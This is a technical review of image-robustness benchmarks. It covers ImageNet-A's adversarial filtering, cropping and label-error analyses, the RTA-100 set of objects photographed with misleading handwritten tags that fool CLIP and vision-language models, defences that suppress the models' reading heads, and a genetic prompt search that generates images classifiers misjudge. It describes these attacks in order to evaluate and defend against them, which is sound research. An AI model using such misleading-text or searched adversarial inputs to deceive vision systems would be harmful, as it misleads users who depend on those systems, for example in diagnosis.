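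In a second, more direct experiment, ten volunteers cut the labelled object out of each photograph, and the team enlarged the cut-outs to the usual input size. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. This gain overstates the effect because ResNet-50 was the filter model, so almost any change to the pictures could only help it. But networks not used in the filtering also improved. ResNeXt-50 rose from 4.81% to 29.42%, and the strongest EfficientNet from 44.73% to 59.63%.

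Cropping both removes the background and enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on the cut-outs with the objects at roughly their original size, and then at twice that size. The first column below gives the object's longer side as a fraction of the picture's.

| Object size | Images | Accuracy, same size | Accuracy, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
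| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| Under 1/16 | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.94% | 27.03% |

Removing the background accounted for about 17 of the 25 points, and enlarging the object accounted for the other 8. The counts of object sizes are also useful because Hendrycks and colleagues never said how many of their images show any given difficulty. In about 41% of the photographs, the object spans no more than a quarter of the picture. In another 2,140, it fills more than half, and ResNet-50 still misclassifies 88% of these objects without the background. The difficulty there is probably the object's pose, its lighting, or something in front of it.

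The volunteers knew the label when they drew the box, so each crop also singled out the labeled object for the network. This limits what the experiment can show about classifiers in use.

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier often works inside a larger system that has already located the object, and that such a classifier should be tested without the background problem. They made ImageNet-A-Plus by removing photographs with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised once cropped, then cropping the remaining 3,286 so that the object took up about as much of the picture as it does in ImageNet. The strongest EfficientNet scored 49.57% on these images, compared with 35.48% on the same photographs uncropped.

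In the human test on this set, the two annotators scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600 images. At least one of them was right on 553, or 92%. Their individual scores are well above the network's but well below the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their students on the original set. They were also the only two of the four recruits to pass the qualifying test. The cleaned set keeps the bias against ResNet-50, because that network filtered the images a second time.

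### How many images a better crop resolves

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the difficulty comes from framing. The usual procedure shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and takes the central 224 by 224 pixels. They instead resized each photograph to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, for a total of 324 versions. They counted a photograph as solved if a network classified at least one version correctly. The table shows the results on ImageNet-A for five of their six networks. The CLIP model is ViT-L/14.

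| Network | Standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 31.37% | 42.23% |
| VGG-16 | 2.69% | 46.69% | 58.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% |
| ViT-B/32 (a transformer) | 9.64% | 68.43% | 78.03% |
| CLIP | 71.28% | 97.16% | 98.45% |
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 18% | 100% |

Choosing the best of 36 crops lets ResNet-50 classify up to 4,176 of the 7,500 images correctly, and choosing from 324 raises that to about 5,000. Both figures are upper bounds, and the second means little because 324 guesses are enough to name all 200 classes. Taesiri and colleagues therefore put chance at 100%. Even if random guesses could repeat, they would include the right class for about 80% of the images.

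The result for 36 crops is much better evidence, since 55.68% is three times the chance level. It is still generous, because Taesiri and colleagues picked those 36 by checking which of the 324 solved the most images, and the count depends on someone who knows the answer choosing the right crop each time.

Taesiri and colleagues also tested a fixed crop, enlarging every photograph and keeping only its centre. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, or about 1,090 images. ViT-B/32 reached 24.69% in the same way, close to the 28.2% of the best model in the ImageNet-A paper. The method works because the objects tend to be in the middle. When crops could be chosen only around a single position, networks solved up to 25 percentage points more of ImageNet-A from the centre than from the worst off-centre position. On ordinary ImageNet and most other sets, the difference was between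 1 and 5 points. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting any better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

The gains were small when no one selected the good crop for the network. Taesiri and colleagues adapted MEMO, a method that adjusts a network for each test photograph so that its predictions become more confident across 16 altered versions of that photograph. With random crops as the altered versions, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 1.31%, and that of a ResNet-50 with better training rose from 7.97% to 13.61%. Most of the 55.68% therefore depends on someone choosing the right crop.

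The order of the networks also changes. With the standard crop, ResNet-50 comes last, behind AlexNet from 2012, because of the filtering. With the best of 36 crops, it overtakes AlexNet and VGG-16, as one would expect from its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### CLIP and the jump in scores

CLIP's 71.28% was far above any score in the ImageNet-A paper, although both appeared in 2021. CLIP wasn't quite the first model to score well. Li and colleagues cite 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a very large network that Google had trained with hundreds of millions of extra pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues had increased a ResNet-50's training data tenfold and reached 11.41%. The later scores suggest that more data can help far more than this, at least with a larger network. Li and colleagues warn that some of the extra training pictures may come from the same websites as ImageNet-A.

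The measurements by Taesiri and colleagues allow a fairly clean comparison because three of their networks have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ObjectNet, in the last column, consists of photographs that people took of objects at home, from prescribed angles and against prescribed backgrounds, and that were not filtered by whether a model misclassified them.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
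|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 0.21% | 36.18% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 9.64% | 30.89% |
| CLIP | 75.03% | 71.28% | 66.32% |

At this level of standard accuracy, the baseline for ImageNet-A is close to chance, so CLIP's effective robustness there is roughly 70 points. CLIP also leads ResNet-50 by 30 points on ObjectNet, so its advantage is real, but it appears more than twice as large on ImageNet-A because the filtering had pushed ResNet-50 down to zero. ViT-B/32 beats ResNet-50 by 9 points on ImageNet-A but trails it by 5 on ObjectNet.

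### Does the set penalise resemblance to its filter?

ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 illustrate the main objection to adversarial filtration. If a test is built from images that one model gets wrong, models that make similar errors will do badly on it, whatever their general quality.

The most thorough test of this objection used language data. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a version of AFLite to filter four sets of questions with each of 18 language models, one model at a time. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. The tested models were trained separately from the filtering models, so a model and its filter might start from the same pre-trained network but would not have the same final weights.

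Stronger filters made the questions harder for all the models. On one set, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none exceeded 45% after the strongest filter. But the models' ranking changed from filter to filter. A model usually dropped several places, and never rose, when the filter shared its starting point. Questions that people wrote to fool a particular model had a similar effect. In the later rounds of one such collection, most models scored at chance, but the targeted model scored clearly below it.

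Phang and colleagues offer a milder explanation for some of the changes in ranking. When filtering leaves all the scores close together and just above chance, a few more right or wrong answers can change the order of the models. That can't explain why models always did worse when the examples were filtered against them.

The evidence for images points the same way, though it wasn't designed as a test. Hendrycks and colleagues report that AlexNet scores 1.77% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-18 only 1.15%, even though ResNet-18 is about 13 points more accurate on ordinary photographs. The difference is small, about 46 images.

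ImageNet-Hard is a much starker example. Taesiri and colleagues collected images from ImageNet-A and six other sets, and kept those that CLIP misclassified in all 324 versions. After cleaning, 10,980 images remained. CLIP scored 1.86% on them, and a higher-resolution CLIP, which wasn't used for filtering, scored 2.02%. None of 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP, reached 16%. AlexNet scored 7.34%, higher than CLIP, even though CLIP beats it by about 70 points on ImageNet-A.

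Defenders of ImageNet-A can reply that its images also fool networks very unlike ResNet-50, including VGG-16, SqueezeNet and the DeiT transformers, which all got most of them wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this wasn't guaranteed, since in one language benchmark BERT's errors had not carried over reliably even to a weaker model. Networks that resemble ResNet-50, the model used as the filter, can also do well. ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152 were both in the top five that Tang and colleagues found.

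The reply shows that the images are difficult for more than two particular networks. The low scores of AlexNet and VGG-16 add little evidence, because both are weaker than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and would fail on the images left after filtering even if the same images were hard for everyone. DeiT is better evidence, but all these networks learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, so their shared failures may come from the training data. CLIP, which learned from other pictures, gets most of ImageNet-A right.

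ImageNet-A seems to contain photographs that were hard for ImageNet-trained networks in general around 2019, so a jump in accuracy from 2% to 70% is meaningful. But a difference of a few points between a ResNet and a transformer may only reflect which is more like the network used to filter the images. One could test this by filtering the original downloads again with a different network and checking whether the ranking holds, as Phang and colleagues did for language.

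### Label errors and the top of the scale

Filtering by errors also raises the share of mislabeled photographs. When a photograph has the wrong label, a good classifier's prediction will not match it, so the filter will count the prediction as a mistake and keep the photograph. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly downloads, or about 814, had wrong labels and all of them passed the basic filter, they would make up 9% of the 8,925 photographs left. The quality of the final labels depends on how many mislabeled photographs the students caught.

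Phang and colleagues found a related effect in two of their language sets, where five people had labelled each question. The stronger the filter model, the less the labellers agreed about the questions that survived. The questions the filter removed in its first round had high agreement throughout. Low agreement can mean that a question is hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

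The cropping experiment gives the most direct evidence for ImageNet-A. Li and colleagues removed 127 of the 7,500 photographs (1.7%) because they showed several of the listed classes or the volunteers couldn't find the object even when they knew the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it, and another labelled "pug" also showed a Rottweiler, another listed class.

That is a low rate for a filtered set, and it suggests that the months of checking by hand were worthwhile. The rate is probably an underestimate, because the volunteers were drawing boxes, not auditing labels. Someone asked to box an agama would be unlikely to notice if the lizard were another species. Taori and colleagues simply assumed that ImageNet-A's creators had reviewed the labels thoroughly.

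Labelling problems can be much worse with a stronger filter, as in ImageNet-Hard. Taesiri and colleagues flagged 3,133 of its images as ambiguous, asked 41 students to check them, and then removed 2,280. They removed another 370 from overlapping classes, such as "bathtub" and "tub". They estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are still wrong.

Label errors matter most when scores are high. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that recent CLIP-style models score 83% to 85% on the original ImageNet validation set and 91% to 93% on a cleaner version. Up to half of their apparent mistakes may therefore be due to label errors, unless the cleaning also removed difficult pictures.

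Researchers still use ImageNet-A. *IronViT* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose image encoder, includes it among five tests of zero-shot classification. PE-Core and SigLIP2, two models trained directly on images and text, have the best averages across the five, but an average doesn't show whether ImageNet-A by itself still separates the leading models. It has less room to do so now, since EfficientNet-L2's 83.7% was already within about 6 points of the estimated human accuracy. If two models score in the nineties, the 127 doubtful photographs alone could account for a gap of 1.7 points between them.

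## RTA-100, 2021 to 2026: photographs of objects with misleading written labels

RTA-100 (RTA stands for "Real-world Typographic Attack") contains a thousand photographs of objects with the wrong name stuck to them. Azuma and Matsui staged each photograph to cause the same kind of mistake, whereas the photographs in ImageNet-A fooled a network by accident.

### Why CLIP reads

In 2021, Goh and others reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that text in a picture can make CLIP misclassify it. In some of their attacks, they put a physical label on an object and photographed it. Wang, Zhao and Larson write in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) that Goh and others suspected the cause was multimodal neurons, units in the network that respond to one concept in several formats, such as a picture and a written word.

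CLIP's training encourages the network to rely on written words, because it rewards matching each picture to its own caption. Suppose a shop's photograph shows a jar with "honey" on the label, and the caption is "organic honey, 500 g". The network can find the caption by recognising the letters, without knowing what honey looks like. Pictures containing words are common online. Wang and colleagues cite a count by Lin and others, who found text in half the images of LAION-2B, a widely used collection of captioned web images. CLIP was trained on a different collection, but it probably contains plenty of text too. Reading is much less useful to an ImageNet classifier, because it learns from class numbers and never sees the class names as words.

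Reading is therefore a shortcut, like recognizing cows by the green pasture behind them. A visible word usually agrees with the caption, so relying on it works for most images but fails when a dog is wearing a tag labeled "mouse".

The confusion also appears when CLIP encodes text. When Azuma and Matsui used CLIP to steer an image generator towards prompts such as "peas", "corn" and "flower", the resulting pictures contained the written words. CLIP's vector for "peas" is evidently close to its vectors for pictures of the word as well as pictures of the vegetable.

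In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied where five OpenCLIP image encoders represent written words. They printed wrong class names on ImageNet photographs. For every layer, they trained one linear classifier to name the object from the encoder's internal vector, and another to name the word. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer. Information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, and at the last layer the word classifier was more than 99% accurate for every encoder. When "mouse" is printed on a photograph of a dog, the encoder still represents the dog. But zero-shot classification compares a single vector with all the class names, and the word can bring that vector closer to "mouse" than to "dog".

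### Two small sets from 2022

Before RTA-100, two teams published photographs of objects with misleading labels on sticky notes, each alongside a defence. The set by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau has 171 images in 19 categories, by Azuma and Matsui's count. The set by Ilharco and others has 110 images in 89 categories and is usually called PAINT, after their defence.

Sets of this size give noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ independent images is

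$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points for 110 images, 3.8 for 171 and 1.6 for 1,000. A score of 50% on the 110 PAINT photographs therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59%.

Researchers may not all be testing on the same images. Hufe and colleagues count 180 images in the older set, and their percentages fit that number (50.56% is 91 out of 180). The percentages another team reported for PAINT in 2026 fit 103 images better than 110.

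### How Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100

Azuma and Matsui describe their procedure in a short appendix. They gathered objects from 100 categories and gave each object a handwritten tag naming a different category from the set, such as "pen" for a frisbee. They used three styles of lettering (normal, bold and italic), four tag colors (yellow, green, blue and pink) and four pen colors (black, red, purple and brown), giving 48 combinations. They chose these features at random beforehand. They then photographed each tagged object from between 10 cm and 2 m away, with the whole word in view. They took all 1,000 photographs with an iPhone X, and each is a square of 3,024 by 3,024 pixels.

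The tags in RTA-100 were physically on the objects when Azuma and Matsui photographed them, so some later descriptions are wrong to call the dataset partly synthetic. The mistake is easy to make because the paper that introduced RTA-100 also introduced ten other test sets in which software printed wrong class names onto existing images. Hufe and colleagues also describe RTA-100 as notes "overlaid onto natural images", which could easily be taken to mean digital editing.

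Azuma and Matsui mention no filter model. They kept photographs whether or not CLIP classified them correctly, so a score on RTA-100 is an ordinary accuracy over staged scenes. No model is guaranteed to score zero, and none scores lower for resembling a model used to select the images. Without a filter, only some of the photographs are natural adversarial examples for any given model. For the CLIP model that Azuma and Matsui tested, 528 of the 1,000 were.

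Azuma and Matsui use both the names of the objects and the words on the tags as candidate classes, so the wrong word is always available as an answer and reading the tag is more likely to cause an error. A tag with "Tuesday" on it might move the image vector just as far, but not straight towards a listed class. Azuma and Matsui don't describe searching for the words that mislead CLIP most, as an attacker might, so the score is closer to an average over ordinary wrong labels than to a worst case.

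The dataset is narrow in other respects. It has no words on distant signs, no partly hidden words, and no text that would normally be there, such as the brand name on a packet.

### The missing photographs without tags

Measuring how much the tags lower a model's accuracy requires photographs of each object with and without its tag. Azuma and Matsui mention no untagged photographs, so RTA-100 provides only the accuracy on tagged objects.

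A low score on RTA-100 alone is ambiguous. A model that scores 50% might recognise 95% of the objects without labels and lose 45 points when the labels are added. Another model with the same score might recognise 55% without labels and lose only 5 points. Only the first is seriously misled by the text. A third photograph of each object, with a blank label, would also be useful because it would separate the effect of the text from the effect of hiding part of the object.

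The ten synthetic sets do allow the comparison, since each altered picture has an original. These are the accuracies of undefended CLIP on five of them:

| Source of the pictures | Original | With a wrong class name printed on |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.02% | 39.10% |
| Caltech101 (common objects) | 88.64% | 63.97% |
| OxfordPets (breeds of cat and dog) | 87.35% | 58.95% |
| StanfordCars (models of car) | 58.72% | 21.02% |
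| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 42.98% | 4.86% |
| Average of all ten | 61.55% | 34.59% |

The average loss is 27 points, but one can't estimate $A_0$ by adding 27 to an RTA-100 score, because the loss varies between datasets. CLIP is about equally accurate on the original ImageNet and StanfordCars pictures, yet it loses 23 points on ImageNet and 38 on StanfordCars.

### Defense-Prefix

Azuma and Matsui built RTA-100 to test their own defence, Defense-Prefix, which changes only the text that describes the classes. Earlier defences changed CLIP's image encoder or its output, which risks harming the model's performance on other tasks and means recomputing any stored image vectors.

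They insert one made-up word before the class name, between "a photo of a" and "mouse". CLIP turns each word of a prompt into a vector before it processes the sentence, and they train only the made-up word's vector. They aim to move the vector for the whole prompt away from pictures of the written word "mouse" while keeping it close to pictures of the animal.

They trained it on pairs of pictures, each consisting of an ImageNet photograph and a copy with a wrong class name printed on it. Write $x$ for the image vector of the original, $\bar x$ for that of the copy, $y$ for the correct class, $p$ for CLIP's usual probabilities and $p'$ for its probabilities when every class name has the prefix. The loss for one pair is

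$$L = \underbrace{-\log p'(y\mid\bar x)}_{\text{defence}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p'(\cdot\mid x)\big)}_{\text{identity}}, \qquad \lambda = 3.$$

The defence term is small when the model names the object despite the printed word. The identity term measures how far the prefix changes CLIP's answers on the untouched photograph, using $D_{\text{KL}}$, a standard distance between two sets of probabilities. When Azuma and Matsui left out the identity term, average accuracy on the ten original datasets fell from 60.91% to 55.43%.

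The Defense-Prefix paper compares its method with two defences from 2022. One, by Materzyńska and her co-authors, applies a learned linear layer to CLIP's outputs, trained to separate what a picture shows from what is written in it. The other, PAINT, trains the image encoder further on pictures with misleading text, then takes a weighted average of the old and new weights. All scores below are for the ViT-B/32 encoder.

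| Defence | RTA-100 | Set of 171 | Set of 110 | Ten ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 43.27% | 50.00% | 61.55% |
| Linear layer | 57.6% | 77.78% | 55.45% | 49.50% |
| PAINT | 53.6% | 53.22% | 58.18% | 59.63% |
| Defense-Prefix | 58.0% | 71.93% | 63.64% | 60.91% |

On RTA-100, Defense-Prefix classifies four more photographs correctly than the linear layer does. Azuma and Matsui report an unweighted average over the three photographic sets, 64.52% for Defense-Prefix and 63.61% for the linear layer, which gives the set of 110 images as much weight as the set of 1,000. When the images are pooled, Defense-Prefix gets 773 of the 1,281 right and the linear layer 770, so the two resist misleading labels about equally well. The reason to prefer Defense-Prefix is in the last column, where the linear layer loses 12 points and Defense-Prefix loses less than one.

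These averages can move by several points for no obvious reason. In another experiment, Azuma and Matsui trained a prefix with only the identity term, which trains it to change nothing. The average over the photographic sets still rose from 46.82% to 51.16%. They call this similar to the original score, and if so, a four-point gain from another defence should also count as similar.

The result for PAINT is a good argument for testing on real photographs. PAINT was the best of the three defences on the synthetic sets, with an average of 49.93% against 44.20% for Defense-Prefix, but the worst on the handwritten notes in RTA-100. Both had trained on printed words, and Azuma and Matsui conclude that Defense-Prefix, their own method, works better when the appearance of the text changes.

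The same prefix also works without retraining in an object detector built on CLIP. It raised the detector's score from 25.0 to 41.0 on a standard detection test with words printed across the objects and the correct boxes supplied in advance. That is still far below the detector's score of 65.5 on clean pictures.

### Switching off the parts that read

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined the image encoder to find which parts process written text. CLIP's larger encoders are transformers, and each layer has several attention heads. A head collects information from some patches of the picture and passes it on. The encoder gathers the information for its final vector in an extra slot called the class token.

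Hufe and colleagues developed a defence called Dyslexify, which blocks attention heads that focus on text. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that strip. In the smallest encoder, most heads showed no preference, but a few in the second half of the network attended to the text far more than the rest. Dyslexify tests the heads in order, starting with the most text-focused, and blocks a head's contribution to the class token if doing so improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. It stops before accuracy on clean pictures has fallen by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. In the smallest encoder, it blocked 8 of 144 heads.

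Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, find the heads without labelled pictures. They take random directions in the space of a head's outputs and calculate how much the patches containing text push the output in each direction, compared with the other patches. They count a head as a reading head if text dominates across many of these directions. The search uses 1,280 images and takes under a minute.

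The table gives RTA-100 accuracy for the five OpenCLIP encoders, from smallest to largest. The Dyslexify column has Hufe and colleagues' own figures, and the other columns come from Liu and colleagues.

| Encoder | Undefended | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3% | 65.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 62.9% | 71.0% | 68.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 63.5% | 68.3% | 76.2% |
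| ViT-g/14 | 50.3% | 58.1% | 62.0% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| Average | 55.1% | 63.6% | 68.5% | 71.7% |

Blocking heads works better than the prefix on every encoder. The order of the two head-based methods is less certain. Dyslexify averaged 67.0% when Liu and colleagues ran it with a small sample of pictures, comparable to what their own method needs. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same team, reports 66.1% for Dyslexify and 70.8% for a more elaborate method that first trains a small dictionary of features for every head. Dyslexify's average thus varies by more than two points depending on how it is run, and its best figure is only about three points below that of its best rival.

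These defences also make models worse at reading, which RTA-100 can't measure because every word in the set is wrong. Hufe and colleagues tested their altered encoders on a word-recognition benchmark, where the task is to pick the written word from a short list. The smallest encoder's score fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. They say such models are unsuitable wherever reading is useful.

The Dyslexify paper also reports a much simpler defence, which runs a text detector over each picture and blurs any text it finds. On ImageNet photographs with printed words, blurring beat Dyslexify for all five encoders, by 11 points in one case. The detector has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify alters the model once. The paper gives no RTA-100 score for blurring. It might work less well there, since a handwritten note is probably harder to detect than printed type, and a blurred note still covers part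 of the object.

Hufe and colleagues suggest medicine as a use for blocking the reading heads. A version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions correctly classified 84.1% of the images in one melanoma dataset. When misleading diagnostic words were added to the images, accuracy fell to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. The words were added digitally, so the test shows that the model is vulnerable but not how often misleading labels would appear in a clinic.

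### Reading errors and other errors

Besides accuracy, Liu and colleagues report the share of photographs for which the model names the word on the tag, which partly makes up for the lack of untagged photographs. On the remaining photographs, the model makes some other error, such as calling a frisbee with "pen" on it a plate. The RTA-100 photographs divide as follows for the undefended encoders.

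| Encoder | Names the object | Names the word | Names something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 4.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3% | 45.8% | 3.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0% | 32.5% | 6.5% |

Accuracy drops by six points from ViT-B/16 to ViT-g/14, because the share of answers that repeat the tag rises by 15 points while other errors fall by only 9. The bigger encoder is probably better at recognising objects but also more easily misled by words. Scores on clean photographs support the claim about object recognition. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Hufe and colleagues measured 74.4% for the smallest encoder and 83.2% for ViT-g/14. The largest encoder doesn't follow the pattern, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on text.

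The split also gives a rough idea of accuracy on the objects without tags. If each model would have been right without the tag on every photograph in its "names the word" column, ViT-g/14 would recognise 96% of the objects and ViT-B/16 would recognise 87%. These are guesses and could be too low or too high. A tag can also cause an error that doesn't repeat its word, by covering part of the object or pulling the vector towards a third class, and some objects in the middle column may be hard to recognise even without a tag.

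Results with the random-direction defence suggest that some of the objects are hard to recognise even without the tag. Averaged over the five encoders, the defence cut the share of answers that repeated the tag from 38.0% to 17.4%, or about 206 fewer per 1,000 photographs. Correct answers rose by only about 165 per 1,000. The other 41 or so became different errors, either because the object was hard to recognise without the word or because the defence had damaged something else. With the defence, about 17% of answers still repeat the tag and 11% are wrong in another way. Better protection against text could fix the 17%, but probably not all of the 11%.

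### Why undefended CLIP scores 47% in one paper and 66% in another

Azuma and Matsui report a score of 47.2% for CLIP without a defence, but Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report 66% in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites the encoder's internal vector as a combination of a few features out of 49,152. They then switched off the 495 features that responded most to text or closely resembled those that did, which raised the score to 72%. Defense-Prefix gave 73%, both alone and combined with this method.

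A gap of 19 points is far too large to be sampling error. There is also a gap on the smaller sets, where Joseph and colleagues report 63% and 54% for undefended CLIP and the older paper reports 50% and 43%. The architecture can't explain the difference, because both papers used ViT-B/32. The test itself seems reliable, since Hufe and colleagues independently ran the same five encoders as Liu and colleagues, and their undefended scores on RTA-100 agree to within 0.3 points.

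The most likely cause is a difference in pre-trained weights. Azuma and Matsui used the original CLIP weights from Radford and colleagues. Joseph and colleagues may have used a ViT-B/32 from OpenCLIP that was trained on LAION-2B, and a model trained on different images could easily depend on text to a different degree. This is a guess, because they identify their encoder only by its architecture. The 66% score is also higher than any of the undefended scores for the five OpenCLIP encoders, one of which is several times larger, so the LAION-2B model would have to score unusually high for its size. Different prompts or a different list of candidate classes could also have changed the score.

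Scores from different papers shouldn't go into one ranking until someone reruns both set-ups. In such a ranking, Joseph and colleagues' undefended CLIP, at 66%, would place above Azuma and Matsui's defended one, at 58%. The benefit of a defence also differs between papers, since Defense-Prefix added 10.8 points in one and about 7 in the other.

### Later test sets and large vision-language models

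In their paper on typographic circuits, Liu and colleagues criticize existing datasets for having little variety in objects or text, since they contain either basic printed text or everyday objects with notes stuck to them. SCAM (2025), by Westerhoff and others, evaluates real-world typographic attacks on multimodal foundation models in general, not only CLIP. Hufe, a co-author, cites it as evidence that the attacks work on both zero-shot classifiers and large vision-language models. SceneTAP, by Cao and others, uses driving scenes and plans misleading text that fits the surroundings.

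Liu and colleagues created more images by asking an image-editing model to add a wrong class name to ImageNet photographs in a way that suits the scene, in one of seven visual styles. The edits typically change about a ninth of the picture. The five undefended encoders average 57.7% on these images, close to their 55.1% on RTA-100. Sticky notes and better-integrated text seem to be about equally misleading, although the two sets show different objects and the edited pictures are synthetic.

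Large vision-language models feed the output of an image encoder, often one like CLIP's, into a language model that answers questions about the picture. Liu and colleagues tested seven open models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions for which the model has to ignore misleading text in the image. Accuracy without a defence ranged from 44.4% for Gemma3-4B to 70.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. Qwen3-VL scored 65.0% with 30 billion parameters, lower than with 8 billion, and InternVL3.5 also did worse with 14 billion than with 8 billion. These are small models by the standards of 2026, and their scores can't be used to estimate accuracy on RTA-100, where the task is to choose among 100 names.

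Liu and colleagues then silenced the reading heads in these models' image encoders. The average improvement ranged from 0.01 to 1.7 points, compared with 12 to 23 points for the CLIP classifiers on RTA-100, though they describe the gains as substantial. Hufe and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem, which is that their defence protects only the class token, while a vision-language model uses information from all the patches. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by silencing the heads for every patch, but the gains were still small.

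Removing these models' ability to read would be the wrong remedy, because people use them to read menus, forms and street signs. If a frisbee has "pen" written on it, a model should answer "pen" when asked to read the text and "frisbee" when asked to name the object. RTA-100 tests only whether the model can name the object.

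## Adversarial images found by searching over descriptions, 2024

Azuma and Matsui chose misleading labels in advance as the source of difficulty in RTA-100. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead used a search to find what would cause errors. They wrote sentences describing animals, generated an image from each with a text-to-image model, and repeatedly recombined the words until a classifier got most of the images wrong. Jia and colleagues later ran the same search with another image generator to make LangAdv.

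The resulting language-induced adversarial images aren't photographs, and some show things that don't exist, such as green dogs. Zhu and colleagues worked with words because a pixel perturbation reveals little about when a classifier fails. If most of the sentences that cause errors contain "foggy", that suggests a weakness people can understand and check.

### The sentence and its score

Every sentence, or prompt, follows one template with seven slots: the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the angle of view. The animal's name is fixed. One prompt might describe two green cats wearing clothes and stretching on a lawn on a foggy day. The template also specifies that the animal faces forward and takes up most of the scene. If the generated image matches that description, it won't have the tiny objects that make part of ImageNet-A hard.

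Each slot has its own list of words. The weather list has eight: sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy and humid. The search can only find conditions that are on the lists, so it would miss a classifier's failures in hail.

To compare prompts, Zhu and colleagues gave each prompt $p$ a fitness score,

$$F(p) = \text{ASR}(p) + \lambda\,\text{SEM}(p), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The first term is the attack success rate, the share of the prompt's pictures that the target classifier gets wrong. The second is a similarity computed with CLIP. If $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $G(p)$ is the generated picture and $g$ is a plain description of the right class, such as "a photo of a cat", then

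$$\text{SEM}(p) = \cos\big(E_I(G(p)),\,E_T(g)\big).$$

The similarity term is meant to keep the animal in the picture. Without it, a prompt could score well by producing an image that nobody would call a cat.

The weight on similarity seems far too small for this job. The generator draws eight pictures per prompt, so one more error adds $1/8 = 0.125$ to the fitness. Similarity has a weight of only 0.1, so it would have to rise by 1.25 to match the gain from one error. That is more than the full range from an unrelated picture (0) to a perfect match (1).

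Yet the similarity term appears to have had a large effect. Zhu and colleagues ran the search with and without it, stopping each time when the attack success rate passed 70%, and collected 50 images from each version. Ten volunteers rated how strongly the intended animal was present on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.1 with the term and 3.3 without it.

It's hard to see how both can be right. The code may have used a rescaled similarity, though this is a guess. CLIP divides its cosines by a temperature of about 0.01, which multiplies them by about 100, and on that scale a gain of only 0.0125 in cosine would offset one error. Chance could also explain the discrepancy, since 50 images could come from as few as seven prompts, and a couple of bad prompts would then lower the average a lot.

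### One generation of the search

The search uses a genetic algorithm that treats prompts as individuals and words as genes. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not access to the internals of the classifier or the image generator. This mattered because the main generator, Midjourney, was a commercial product whose weights aren't public.

For each animal, the algorithm starts with 20 prompts whose slots it fills at random. Midjourney draws eight pictures for each, the classifier labels all 160, and every prompt gets its fitness. The algorithm then picks pairs of parents, with a probability proportional to fitness:

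$$P(\text{pick } p_i) = \frac{F(p_i)}{\sum_j F(p_j)}.$$

The table works this out for an invented population of four prompts.

| Prompt | Errors in 8 pictures | Similarity | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.20 | 0.770 | 44.4% |
| B | 5 | 0.30 | 0.655 | 37.8% |
| C | 2 | 0.28 | 0.278 | 16.0% |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 1.7% |

CLIP finds A's pictures much less catlike than B's, but A is still the likelier parent because of one extra error.

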